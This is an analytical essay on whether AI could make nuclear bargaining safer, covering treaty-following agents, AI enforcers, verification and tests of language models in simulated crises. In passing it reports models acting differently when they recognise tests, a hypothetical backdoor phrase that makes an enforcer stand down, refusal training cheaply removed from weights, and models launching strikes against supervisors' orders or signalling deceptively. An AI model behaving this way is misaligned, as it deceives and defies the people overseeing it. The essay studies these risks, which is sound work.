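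The post treats leaders' trust in AI as less of a problem. It predicts that AI will be running much of the economy and the armed forces by then, so leaders will already rely on the systems that recommend the deal. But a leader may trust an AI to run the army *because* it is loyal to that leader, whereas an AI that enforces a deal must be willing to act against the leader.

The author doesn't know when such deals would become possible. They may not require superhuman intelligence, and "a billion saintly human-level AIs" might be enough. But building and verifying a deal could be slow, and one actor might gain a decisive advantage in the meantime. AI would also shift power faster, which makes promises harder to believe, though the author thinks higher stakes would increase the pressure to negotiate.

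One commenter objects that the post ignores the obvious alternative, in which the fear of losing without an agreement could become intolerable as the stakes rise, and "the situation ends in fire". The commenter asks why AI would improve coordination faster than it increases the risk of someone taking everything. The post doesn't answer this question. It predicts that states will negotiate or make threats while they still can when a rival nears a decisive advantage, but brinkmanship starts with such threats.

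### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

A more modest approach lets each state keep its own AI but has the AI refuse certain orders. *Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) proposes agents that carry out their government's instructions except where doing so would breach a particular treaty. *Law-Following AI 3* suggests possible terms for such treaties. For example, the two leading AI nations could agree to split the economic gains and not to race, or some states could give up military AI in return for security assurances.

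The AI in the original LessWrong exchange, which does whatever its user means, is close to what Maas and Olasunkanmi call a henchman. It may break a treaty without an order if it judges that this would help its government. Rivals can't tell whether anyone ordered the violation, so they may assume someone did, and a government that intends to keep its promises can't prove that intention. Conscience or fear of prosecution sometimes leads human officials to refuse illegal orders or leak them to the press, but a henchman has neither. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite experiments in which people cheated more when they delegated a task to AI, and machines complied with requests to cheat much more often than human agents did.

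The argument that AI-enhanced bargaining would make nuclear war less likely therefore can't rely on AI systems being completely loyal to their leaders. A leader whose AI will follow any order has trouble making believable promises, so even a selfish leader may get better deals with an AI that sometimes refuses.

Maas and Olasunkanmi describe how the refusal could work. Before acting, the agent writes out its reasoning. It looks for treaty provisions that its plan might breach and considers the plausible readings of each. If the text is unclear, it consults other sources, such as the rulings of a tribunal set up by the treaty. It then estimates how likely the plan is to breach the treaty. If the risk is above an agreed limit, it refuses and may suggest a lawful alternative. Doing this before every action would take too many resources, so agents would need rules of thumb for when to look closely.

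Suppose a treaty bars A from hunting B's missile submarines in certain waters. One of A's agents cleans up sonar recordings, another plans the routes of research ships, and a third looks for patterns in the results. Each could conclude that its own task is legal, although together they are hunting submarines. Maas and Olasunkanmi recognise this problem with teams of agents but don't have a solution.

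Legal skill is probably not the main difficulty. Researchers anonymously entered AI-written arguments in the 2025 Jessup competition, a mock international court case for students, and the scores ranged from average to nearly perfect. The judges found the arguments weaker in substance than in organisation, but AI has improved a lot since then.

It is harder to know whether the reasoning an agent writes down is what produces its decision. The legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis found that AI models could correctly describe how to identify customary international law but hadn't used that method to reach their own answers. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that the parties could test each other's agents until they were satisfied with the results, whatever the reasoning behind them. People can't observe a judge's reasoning directly either, but some AI models behave differently when they recognise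 a test, so good results would be weaker evidence than a judge's record.

Two treaty-following agents could also disagree in good faith. States are unlikely to deploy agents that ignore their interests, so each side's agents might look for a defensible reading of the treaty that suits their government, as its lawyers do, rather than the best reading, as a neutral judge would. A's agents might then consider a naval patrol legal while B's consider it a breach. A tribunal could reduce such disputes by ruling on hypothetical cases in advance.

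Treaty law requires interpreters to consider how the parties have applied a treaty since signing it, so a state could also try to mislead AI agents by flooding the internet with false accounts of how the treaty was applied. A network called Pravda has already published as many as 10,000 pro-Russian articles a day, probably to influence what AI models learn. Agents would be harder to fool if they relied only on authenticated records.

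The legal obstacles look manageable. Maas and Olasunkanmi see no need to make AI agents legal persons. They argue that an AI that runs on a state's computers and follows its prompts is already covered by the International Law Commission's 2001 articles, which make a state responsible for conduct under its instructions or control. Others disagree because, under the Commission's commentary, an act of the state must involve some human action. The parties could settle the matter by accepting responsibility for their AI agents in the treaty. The treaty should also name the agents it covers, or an agent might reason that it isn't bound because treaties bind only states.

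A larger gap is that when the agents refuse a forbidden order, a government could still give it to its own officers, a private company, or an AI it never declared. The protection is therefore strongest for tasks that people can't do without AI, such as picking out a submarine's faint signal in years of sonar data, and weak for launching missiles, which people have been able to do without AI for decades.

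### Convincing a rival that you won't attack

Patell and Guest consider what a single state could do without a treaty. They imagine that the United States leads in AI and wants to persuade its rivals that it will never use that lead to threaten their survival. Whatever it does has to keep working after it becomes far more powerful and its leaders change.

Gestures that require sacrifice don't solve this. Suppose the United States would lose 20 units of value in a preventive war, and an aggressive American government would value domination at 100. A restrained government would give up as much as 20 to avoid the war, while an aggressive one would give up as much as 120, because avoiding the war also gives it the chance to dominate. The aggressive government can therefore copy any gesture a restrained one is willing to make, so the gesture doesn't show the rival which kind of government it faces.

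A penalty that applies only if the United States breaks its promise is more useful. If the penalty is at least 100, even an aggressive government does better by keeping its word, so the rival can rely on the promise without knowing which kind of government it faces.

It is hard to make the penalty for breaking a promise large enough. A public promise puts a country's reputation at stake, but American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an enemy, and a country that dominated the world would have less need of others' goodwill. In one version of Patell and Guest's model, an aggressive government reveals itself by refusing to make the promise. But it refuses only if it would rather fight at once than leave its advantage unused, so the rival learns that the government is aggressive and the two go to war.

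The United States could also put something valuable in escrow with a third party, which would keep it if the United States attacked. Money is a poor choice, because a growing economy could make the sum trivial, and an aggressive government could attack as soon as it got the money back. Patell and Guest think computer chips are more promising. The United States could house many of its AI chips in a country it has little control over and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States attacked. A dominant United States might try to recover them by force, but it would have to strike its rival and the host at the same time.

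More ambitiously, the United States could try to remove its own ability to attack. It could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into its model specifications, the documents that set out how developers want an AI to behave. It has already pledged such respect in the UN Charter and the Shanghai Communiqué. Even if someone could get around the specification, adopting it would provide some evidence of American intentions.

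Making it a guarantee would be far harder. Developers can't yet make AI refuse reliably, and rivals would have to believe both that every American AI they know about refuses and that America has no hidden ones. An AI that refused to attack anyone could still do research that people later turned into a weapon. Since AI helps to build new AI, each generation would have to refuse to build a successor without the same limits. The guarantee would work only if developers couldn't change an AI's goals, but being able to correct an AI whose goals turn out to be wrong is a basic safety measure.

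Countries could build some limits into the weapons themselves. In 1987 the engineer Eric Drexler proposed "active shields", which can fire only in response to aggression. Such a weapon has to detect whether an attack has happened, and both its owner and the enemy would have reasons to deceive it. A geographical limit is simpler, because the weapon only has to determine its location. Patell and Guest give the example of an American nuclear missile that disables itself on entering a rival's airspace. But that missile couldn't retaliate either, so a country that limited its whole arsenal in this way would lose its deterrent. If the missile unlocked after an attack, it would again have to detect whether there had been one.

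An agreement could also include an automatic penalty. If sensors detected an American first strike, a switch could cut the power to important military data centres. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran worked somewhat like this, since UN sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A false alarm would be much more dangerous than under the Iran deal, because a rival that could fake the evidence of an American strike could switch off American defences before attacking.

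Patell and Guest conclude that restraint is hard to make credible if rivals are confident that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and will want to use it against them, and more feasible if rivals are realistically uncertain about both.

For the leader who values domination at −500 and nuclear war at −1,000, the effect of measures that halve the chance of domination depends on how likely it was to begin with. If domination was certain, a preventive strike only had to be more likely to stop the rival than to start a nuclear war. With the measures in place, it has to be three times as likely. If the chance of domination was only 6 percent, halving it raises the required ratio from about 32 to about 66. A frightened leader might still find a strike that meets a ratio of three, but hardly any strike would meet a ratio of 66.

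Reassurance needn't last forever, because the rival may catch up. But some measures meant to reassure could backfire. For example, opening secret weapons programmes to more oversight might suggest to rivals that alarming new AI weapons are coming.

### Who checks the checker?

All of these designs require each side to verify claims about the other's AI. B could show inspectors a model that follows the treaty but run a different one. It could also retrain the approved model after the inspectors leave, since anyone with a model's weights can cheaply remove its tendency to refuse instructions.

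Inspectors could catch both tricks by comparing a digital fingerprint of the running model with that of the approved one, if they could trust the hardware that reports it. They would have to repeat this check for as long as the treaty lasted, and approve each new version. They also couldn't check a model in a data centre they didn't know about. Maas and Olasunkanmi think many states would struggle to hide data centres, because spies and unusual electricity use could reveal them.

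Matching fingerprints prove that a model is the approved one, but not that the approved model is safe. Suppose A and B train an enforcer together, and A's engineers secretly teach it to stand down when it sees a certain phrase. If B thinks there is a 5 percent chance that A has done this, the deal is worth about −25 to B, which is much better than the −250 it expects from racing. The same is true for A if it suspects B equally, so both sides can tolerate some suspicion and still prefer the deal. But if A's AI is so much better that B thinks the chance of sabotage is 60 percent, the deal is worth −300 to B, and B would rather race. Joint training is therefore least convincing to the weaker side when the gap in AI ability is large.

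Under joint custody, B can block its own punishment if the enforcer can act only when both A and B turn a key. If one key is enough, A can use the enforcer as a weapon. Giving a third state a key and requiring any two of the three keys would avoid both problems, but A and B would then compete to control that third state. A or B could also send soldiers to the building where the enforcer runs.

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that any world police would pose the same danger, because a force strong enough to be credible is also worth capturing. It considers a jointly built army under AI control more promising, because the AI's motives could in principle be tamper-proof and easy to verify. That would require the two sides to solve the problems of sabotage and substitution first. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* instead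 proposes protecting states from the enforcer by letting them keep collective off-switches and, in extreme cases, intervene alone. This makes a tyrannical enforcer less likely, but states that want to cheat could use the same powers to stop a fair one.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* requires less trust in anyone's AI. In this detailed scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* summarises how they could make AI progress reversible. Each government would either give its rival kill switches for any data centres it built after the deal, or build them in third countries. The United States would build in Mongolia, for example, and China in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each side could destroy the other's new computers without killing anyone or attacking the other's home territory.

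China would only need to know that it could destroy the computers in Mongolia, which is much easier to check than a promise about the AI's motives. But destroying the computers wouldn't erase inventions they had already produced, and copies of the best models could be running elsewhere. The threat works best if inspectors notice cheating before it has achieved much.

Until an enforcer has proved itself, a nuclear state's safest backstop is probably its own arsenal. If B captures the enforcer, A can still deter an attack on its existence if it has a secure arsenal, but it has no remedy if it has already given up its weapons. States that took the path in *Freeing Thucydides* would therefore be wise to disarm last, though this means living with nuclear risk for longer.

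### What such a peace would contain

*Freeing Thucydides* expects that, if all of this works, small agreements will grow into comprehensive ones, perhaps very quickly, because states that could find acceptable permanent terms would rather settle the matter than leave it open to challenge. The terms would depend on who held power at the time.

The timing of the deal would therefore matter greatly. In an example from Forethought, the United States and China each control 10 units of resources. Whichever gains a decisive advantage will control 10,000, and the other will be left with 1. If each country values every tenfold increase equally, an even chance of winning is worth the same to it as a guaranteed 100 units, whereas a deal could give each 5,000.

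But if the United States becomes 99 percent sure of winning, it will want at least about 9,120 units, leaving China with at most about 880. China should therefore want to sign early, and so should the United States if it doesn't yet know that it will win. Forethought's paper argues that such deals can only be made early, because they depend on both sides being unsure who would win.

The benefit in this example comes entirely from leaders' dislike of risk. A leader who thinks 10,000 units are twice as good as 5,000 would value the gamble at 5,000.5 and see no reason to split evenly. But if racing also carries a 1 percent chance of a nuclear war that leaves both sides with nothing, the gamble is worth about 4,950, and even this leader prefers the split.

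Parties that sign early also rely on untested enforcement and on judgements they may come to regret. Forethought suggests agreeing on only the next twenty years or so at first. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after thirty years, which arguably helped the parties to sign it when they didn't know what Antarctica's resources were worth. But as an expiry date approaches, each side has a reason to race for a stronger bargaining position, and the deal may fall apart.

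The comments on finm's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026), a summary of the Forethought paper, include three alternatives. OscarD suggests that the two countries build one superintelligence together and agree on its moral education. Each country presumably believes that honest reflection would vindicate its own values, so each might expect to do well. The shared AI would also solve the enforcement problem.

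Michael Dickens replies that if the two governments can cooperate that well, they should agree not to build superintelligence until there is a broad consensus on how to do it safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes such a deal, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the scale of AI training, track AI chips and ban dangerous research, while people kept access to today's useful AI. The deal would also slow the shift in power that makes preventive war tempting, without requiring anyone to trust an AI enforcer.

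Owen Cotton-Barratt suspects that wise deals would look quite different from anything in the paper. He suggests agreeing only on general principles and trusting wiser people in the future to interpret them fairly. This would make mistakes easier to correct, but vague principles would also make it easier for a stronger B to reinterpret its promises, as A originally feared, unless the interpreter were independent of B.

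People disagree about whether a permanent settlement would be good. Forethought thinks shared power would leave more room for different values than a world with one winner. A commenter on *Freeing Thucydides* thinks deals could make the future very good, because they would weaken the competitive pressures that push everyone towards results nobody wants. But an enforcer that never dies and has no rivals would also preserve a bad settlement. *Freeing Thucydides* warns that if AI systems are loyal to leaders instead of countries, the leaders of the major powers could take everything from everyone else and make the arrangement permanent.

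In the Treaty of Tordesillas of 1494, Spain and Portugal divided the newly claimed lands beyond Europe between themselves without consulting the people who lived there. Other European powers later ignored the treaty, but if AI systems enforced a similar agreement, they might prevent countries left out of it from doing the same.

Giving everybody a share wouldn't necessarily fix this. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for part of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and sold their vouchers almost immediately for very little, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich. Poor countries given a share of the future might also sell it for very little.

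A country's share would depend largely on how much harm it could do by refusing to sign. North Korea would probably be included in the negotiations because it has nuclear weapons, while Bangladesh, with more than six times as many people, might not. If governments expected such a settlement, some of those without nuclear weapons would have a new reason to get them before the talks began.

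## How AI models behave in simulated crises and negotiations

All these designs assume that AI would help rivals reach a settlement, and researchers have begun to test how real models behave in simulated crises. The case for AI-enhanced bargaining depends on AI that advises and negotiates well, but the best-known results come from simulations in which AI plays the national leader.

### AI as the decision-maker

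In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had large language models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear superpowers. The three models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in total.

On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, and then chose a public signal and an action, which didn't have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. They chose from 30 actions, described only in words, that ran from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the rival's capital and population centres. The more aggressive side gained territory, roughly in proportion to how much more aggressive it was. A side that got far enough ahead won at once, and in games with a deadline the side ahead at the end won. Payne also gave any action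 at the nuclear level a 5 to 15 percent chance of accidentally becoming one to three steps more aggressive, and only the side that made the move knew it was an accident.

Payne counted tactical nuclear use (strikes on military targets) in 95 percent of the games and threats of strategic strikes on cities in 76 percent. All-out strategic war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times GPT-5.2 chose something less extreme that the accident rule turned into all-out war. In a companion article, *Shall we play a game?* (2026), Payne stresses that the models treated battlefield nuclear weapons as just another step in escalation but nearly always stopped short of destroying cities.

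The 95 percent figure may be somewhat too high. Payne counts every action from a limited nuclear strike upwards as tactical use, but two of the six actions in that range are threats. The count also seems to include moves that reached that range only by accident. *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), from King's College London, gives the same percentage for threats. Nuclear moves were also a small part of play. According to *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on LessWrong, even the most aggressive model chose actions in Payne's range no more than 11 percent of the time.

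The most worrying result for bargaining is that the models never made a concession, although eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, including a symbolic gesture and a ceasefire proposal. The mildest action they took was to return to their pre-crisis positions, which they did 45 times, or in about 7 percent of moves. After a move at the nuclear level, which could be as little as announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration, the rival reduced its aggression only 25 percent of the time. For moves at or above a limited strike, Payne gives 18 percent in one place and 14 percent in another.

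Deadlines changed the results dramatically. Leaving out the games that models played against themselves, the wins were:

| | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deadline | 0 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 |
| Deadline | 6 of 8 | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 |

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 typically went no further than moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, and its rivals learned to exploit its restraint. With a deadline, it typically went as far as threatening all-out attack. In one game about mineral rights, it was behind on the last turn and chose a limited nuclear strike, reasoning that the alternative was certain defeat. The same logic applies in the winner-takes-all race, where a leader accepts far more risk once losing is permanent.

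The deadline games also had different storylines, some about national survival, so the deadline may not fully explain the results. But Payne reports that GPT-5.2 held back in earlier rounds of one survival scenario when no deadline was enforced.

The models were often good at predicting each other, but this didn't always help them. In one game, Claude was close to total victory with a turn left. GPT-5.2 had not followed through on an earlier nuclear threat, and Claude took this as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won. Gemini twice cited GPT-5.2's record of restraint just before GPT-5.2 destroyed Gemini. A fairly accurate picture of their rival had made Claude and Gemini less careful, as it did for the state with the 90 percent accurate AI in the earlier example.

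Claude's own signals were also hard for rivals to rely on. At low levels of conflict, its actions matched its signals 84 percent of the time. But in the middle of the escalation ladder, where nuclear moves begin, it acted more aggressively than it had announced 70 percent of the time. A rival that had learned to trust Claude's signals at low levels would often have underestimated how aggressively it would act at this stage.

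### Is it the models or the game?

Payne's rules give the players very little to bargain over. One side's gain in territory is the other's loss, and no division counts as a win for both. A model that proposes a ceasefire while its rival attacks loses territory. Nuclear strikes wear down both sides' forces, but deaths don't count against the winner, and nobody inside either state can refuse an order or remove the leader. The consequences of war that make the bargaining range so wide in a real nuclear crisis are therefore mostly missing, and refusing to concede is often a good strategy.

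Some of the prompts also strongly encourage nuclear use. In the scenario in which Gemini chose all-out war, both players were told that whoever struck first would probably survive, and that success required "decisive nuclear action". Payne describes the scenarios as deliberately artificial and thinks 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions.

The LessWrong critique focuses on the simulation's 46 accidents in 21 games, which could only make a move more aggressive. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars began with an accident and ended the game immediately, so the model had no chance to explain or back down. Some press coverage misreported these accidents. Jacobs's *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes* describes them as the models' choices, although the simulation imposed them.

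Panda and Reddie, two specialists in nuclear wargames, object more broadly in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026) that games between language models are evidence about language models, not about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. They suspect that the models escalate because of their training data. The classic texts on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, while their private doubts rarely get into the data. Panda and Reddie suggest that strategists should write more about how to live with defeat when the alternative is nuclear war.

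This objection matters less here than it would in a study of human leaders, because the hopeful argument is about what AI would do. But if the objection is right about the cause of the models' behaviour, different training might change that behaviour fairly easily.

The closest thing to a replication points to a different cause, the instructions given to the AI players. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. The players set their own goals and could make any move. They avoided war, though they carried out nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. Finally, they told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

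They ran each version only a few times and changed more than one thing from Payne's design, so they can't tell whether the goals or the freedom of movement made the difference. They propose a few hundred runs with a single model to find out.

If AI models' behavior in simulated crises depends on the goals they are given, the implications for the argument that AI-enhanced bargaining would make nuclear war less likely are mixed. The models would have no built-in preference for nuclear war, but the argument assumes that AI does what its user wants, and a leader in a border dispute may well want to settle it on their own terms. Instructing the AI to seek the best outcome after accounting for the risk of war might work much better, but someone would have to think to give that instruction.

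Other simulations have produced more limited wars. In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, Leo Keay describes hundreds of runs of crises such as an American-Chinese conflict over Taiwan in 2030. A side tended to turn to nuclear weapons when it was about to lose the conventional war in the region, well before its survival was in doubt. Nuclear use usually stayed limited, and the crises most often ended in stalemates, pauses or bargaining under severe damage. Keay's exercises with human players led to similar conclusions, but he had given the model doctrine, historical cases and lessons from wargames, so the agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.

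Earlier work found similar problems. Rivera, Schneider and colleagues (2024) found in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* that all five models they tested escalated, in rare cases to nuclear use. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes a 2025 test of 12 later models, in which some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. A leader who lets such a system act alone therefore can't be sure it will follow orders.

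Restraint can also fail. In the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct AI vs. Human Decisionmaking in a Simulated Taiwan Strait Conflict* (2024), the Chinese side backed down against an aggressive human team but invaded Taiwan when it faced a more cautious AI team. This is only an anecdote, but it fits GPT-5.2's losses in Payne's open-ended games. When GPT-5.2 played itself in one of those scenarios, the game lasted all 40 turns and neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. Claude's game against itself ended in seven turns. Two governments might therefore be safest if both used a restrained AI, but each would be tempted to switch to one more likely to win.

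### AI as the adviser

Payne doesn't expect anyone to give a chatbot control of missiles. But militaries already use AI to inform decisions, and Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* reports that the US military used Claude during its raid to capture Nicolás Maduro in January 2026. Tong Zhao, a nuclear policy researcher whom Jacobs quotes, thinks planners may rely more on AI when they have very little time.

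In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested eight AI models as advisers. They wrote 151 scenarios, varied the country receiving the advice and some of the wording, and asked each model every resulting question five times, collecting 380,560 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose among doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons.

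Each of the eight models recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of these answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8 to 22 percent depending on the model. The models included GPT-5.2, which had readily escalated in Payne's deadline games. There is little reason to think that it has a fixed attitude to nuclear war that only one of the experiments measured correctly.

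Part of the difference arises because each game contains many moves. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, with two players moving each turn. If each of those 32 moves had an independent 2 percent chance of being a nuclear strike, about 48 percent of games would include at least one. A low rate per answer is therefore less reassuring if leaders ask for advice throughout a long crisis and take it every time.

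The advice was also unstable. All five runs gave the same answer to only 43 percent of the escalation questions. For 24 percent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who wanted a particular recommendation could often get it by asking again. Language may matter too. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English.

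The models' advice varied greatly depending on the country they were advising. On average, they recommended nuclear threats or use in 31 percent of answers for North Korea and 10 percent for the United States. This gap may reflect differences in the states' doctrines rather than bias. Jensen and colleagues examined a sample of the models' explanations and found that a quarter of those for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. But an adviser that repeats a state's doctrine may do little to help that state get out of a crisis.

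The benchmark also tests whether models advise a state to cooperate with an agreement that limits nuclear weapons or their spread, a question closer to bargaining. The Chinese model GLM-4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro advised against cooperating about 70 percent of the time. GPT-5.2 advised cooperating 56 percent of the time.

These figures probably make the models look more hostile to agreements than they are, because the only choices were to cooperate or not. Jensen and colleagues reran a small sample of the questions with "None of the above" as an extra option. The models chose it in 14 of 24 answers about arms control, and in all 14 they proposed cooperating on conditions. A good human negotiator would often say the same. This result is also the opposite of what happened in Payne's games, where the models had plenty of concessions to choose from but could not make one conditional on the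 rival making one too.

An adviser also has to understand the other side's politics. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) tested models on the early stages of the 2026 conflict in the Middle East, giving them only the information available at each moment. The models often reasoned well about military posture and material limits, but were less reliable where several parties had unclear political aims. A mediator would spend much of its time on those aims.

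### AI as the negotiator

Negotiation experiments are more encouraging, partly because the players have something to gain from agreeing. In 2025 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues at MIT held a tournament in which people wrote instructions for AI negotiators, which then bargained with each other more than 100,000 times. Warm negotiators, which were friendly and showed interest in the other side, reached deals more often. When there were several issues to trade, reaching more deals helped them create more total value and get more for themselves. But in negotiations that ended in a deal, warm negotiators got less and dominant ones got more.

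The lesson for a government depends on how bad failure is. Suppose a tough negotiator gets 60 points from a deal but fails to reach one 10 percent of the time, while a warm one gets 50 points and fails 2 percent of the time. If failure scores zero, the tough one is better, with an average of 54 against 49. If failure leads to a crisis that scores minus 200, the tough one's average falls to 34 and the warm one's only to 45. A government that chose a negotiator by its record in commercial deals would pick the wrong one for a nuclear crisis.

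AI has also done well as a mediator. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked small groups of people in Britain for their opinions on divisive political questions. An AI drafted a statement meant to win the whole group's support, the participants criticised it, and the AI revised it. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators, and the groups ended up less divided. But participants had little to gain by lying about their views, and nobody had to give anything up afterwards. Heads of government have strong reasons to misstate what they would accept, and a statement that both sides can sign may leave the hardest issues undecided.

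Neither experiment tested whether the parties would keep a dangerous promise. The board game Diplomacy comes closer, because its players negotiate in private and can break their word. In 2022 a system by Bakhtin and colleagues reached human-level play by combining a language model with strategic planning. According to Payne, AI in such work showed impressive skill at negotiating and a troubling tendency to deceive.

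Payne also describes his earlier tournaments with Baptiste Alloui-Cros, in which models made nearly 32,000 decisions in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. OpenAI's models kept cooperating even against hostile opponents, which was disastrous for them. Google's models exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against those that cheated. Anthropic's model was more flexible. So current models can cooperate without a court to enforce the deal, but whether they do depends on the model and its opponents.

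### Finding a deal and keeping it

The ability to find good trades should carry over to nuclear bargaining at least in part. Suppose A and B can split their differences in a way that needs no trust and is worth 50 to each. An AI finds a trade worth 70 to each if both keep it, but −20 to A if B cheats. A should prefer this trade to the split if the chance that B cheats is below about 22 percent. If human negotiators had found only a trade worth 55 to each, with the same loss from cheating, the threshold would have been about 7 percent. A can therefore accept a higher risk of cheating when the trade is better, even if the AI does nothing to make B more honest.

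However, in a dispute between nuclear rivals, A may estimate that chance at far above 22 percent, and the estimate could rise if B's negotiator is an AI known for saying one thing and doing another. In a market, a contract usually protects A from this, but nuclear rivals have no court to enforce one.

The most informative experiment would include a settlement that both sides prefer to war, give each side private limits on what it will accept, and let either side break the deal later. Researchers could run the same crisis with human advisers, with an AI adviser on each side, and with an AI mediator, then count the wars and the settlements that held. Payne's games had no such settlement, and the people in DeepMind's groups couldn't start a war if they disliked the result.

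## Whether better bargaining would arrive before the dangers

Even if experiments showed that AI mediators work, rival governments might take years to trust one. Meanwhile, AI could be speeding up weapons research and giving leaders new reasons to fear each other. Premise 3, that AI fixes more bargaining failures than it creates, could therefore be false at first and true later. The risk of nuclear war would depend heavily on how long the first period lasts.

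Suppose, with invented numbers, that without advanced AI the chance of nuclear war is 0.5 percent a year, or about 22 percent over fifty years. With AI, the yearly chance rises to 3 percent until rivals have bargaining tools they trust, then falls to 0.1 percent. If the dangerous period lasts ten years, the fifty-year risk rises to about 29 percent. If it lasts five, the risk falls to about 18 percent. The break-even point is a little under seven years. In the ten-year case, even tools that cut the later risk to zero would leave the fifty-year risk at about 26 percent, still higher than the 22 percent without AI.

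### No lasting peace, or a failure to find one

Owen Cotton-Barratt's *AI takeoff and nuclear war* considers a period in which AI automates scientific and technological research. He expects the risk of nuclear war to rise in that period, for two reasons.

"Fundamental instability" means there is no peaceful arrangement that everyone has an interest in maintaining. Second strikes may have become impossible, for example, or one country may be about to outmatch all the others and have no credible way to promise it won't disempower them. "Failure to navigate" means that a lasting arrangement exists but leaders don't reach it. They may hold out for terms they wrongly think are fair, or the only arrangement that would last may be so complicated and unfamiliar that they can't learn to trust it in time.

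A better negotiator mostly helps with failure to navigate. Under fundamental instability, both sides may prefer some deal to war, so premise 1 can be true, but at least one side would break any deal they made. Somebody then has to change the situation itself, for instance by building an enforcer or making arsenals harder to destroy. The two problems may also be hard to tell apart, so a leader who wrongly thinks no deal can last may attack.

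Cotton-Barratt expects rapid change to make both problems worse, because faster research makes promises harder to believe and gives states more secrets. A state with a new weapon can't easily demonstrate it on a small scale, because its rivals would study the demonstration and prepare a defence. The state may therefore be unable to use its advantage to negotiate a better settlement, and able to use it only in a war.

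Leaders' incentives may change too. A dictator who expects to rule through AI needs fewer human supporters, and elected leaders may come to believe that elections won't decide their future. New disputes could also arise over stakes that are hard to divide, such as when one government wants nobody to build powerful AI and another is determined to build it.

Someone who finds all this too speculative might assume that AI is as likely to cut the risk tenfold as to raise it tenfold. Cotton-Barratt points out that even this would be alarming. If the risk is now 0.5 percent a year, it would become either 0.05 or 5 percent, which averages to about 2.5 percent, or five times today's risk.

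### Why trusted tools could come late

Cotton-Barratt expects that, by default, the risks will rise before there are effective tools that people trust enough. One reason to agree is that the dangerous uses of AI need less trust. A navy can use a better program for analysing sonar recordings as soon as its own officers trust it, but an AI that inspects arsenals or judges treaty disputes is useless until the rival trusts it as well.

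Clifton and colleagues add that early AGIs might be able to start destructive conflicts before they can examine each other's inner workings or design successors that others can inspect. If so, they may not be much better than people at proving what they know or binding themselves to a deal.

Competition could also delay the tools. Making an AI transparent enough for a rival to inspect takes time, and a state that takes it may fall behind. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. So if making American AI inspectable took six months, the United States would lose its lead. China would also be reluctant to go first, since it would fall further behind.

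Waiting may also make agreements harder to verify. The proposal by Scher and colleagues relies on frontier AI needing thousands of expensive, specialised chips. It would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. But if more countries learn to make such chips, inspectors will find the chips harder to track. The proposal cites independent experts whose median forecasts for when AI research will be automated range from 2028 to 2033. If they are right, governments have about one to seven years to set up the monitoring, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for it doesn't exist yet.

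### When a little credibility is worse than none

Clifton and colleagues also argue that although perfect commitment and disclosure might remove some causes of conflict, a small improvement could embolden states to make more threats and carry out more of them. They say that some of the Center on Long-Term Risk's internal modelling supports this.

Suppose A can threaten to punish B unless B makes a concession that would give A 10 and take 10 from B. A would lose 30 by punishing B. There is an 80 percent chance that B is fragile and would lose 100 if punished, and a 20 percent chance that B is sturdy and would lose only 20. A doesn't know which. Both sides know how likely A is to carry out the threat.

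| Chance that A carries out the threat | What B would do | Chance of conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Refuse, so A makes no threat | 0% |
| 20% | Give in if fragile, refuse if sturdy | 4% |
| 40% | Give in if fragile, refuse if sturdy | 8% |
| 60% | Give in | 0% |

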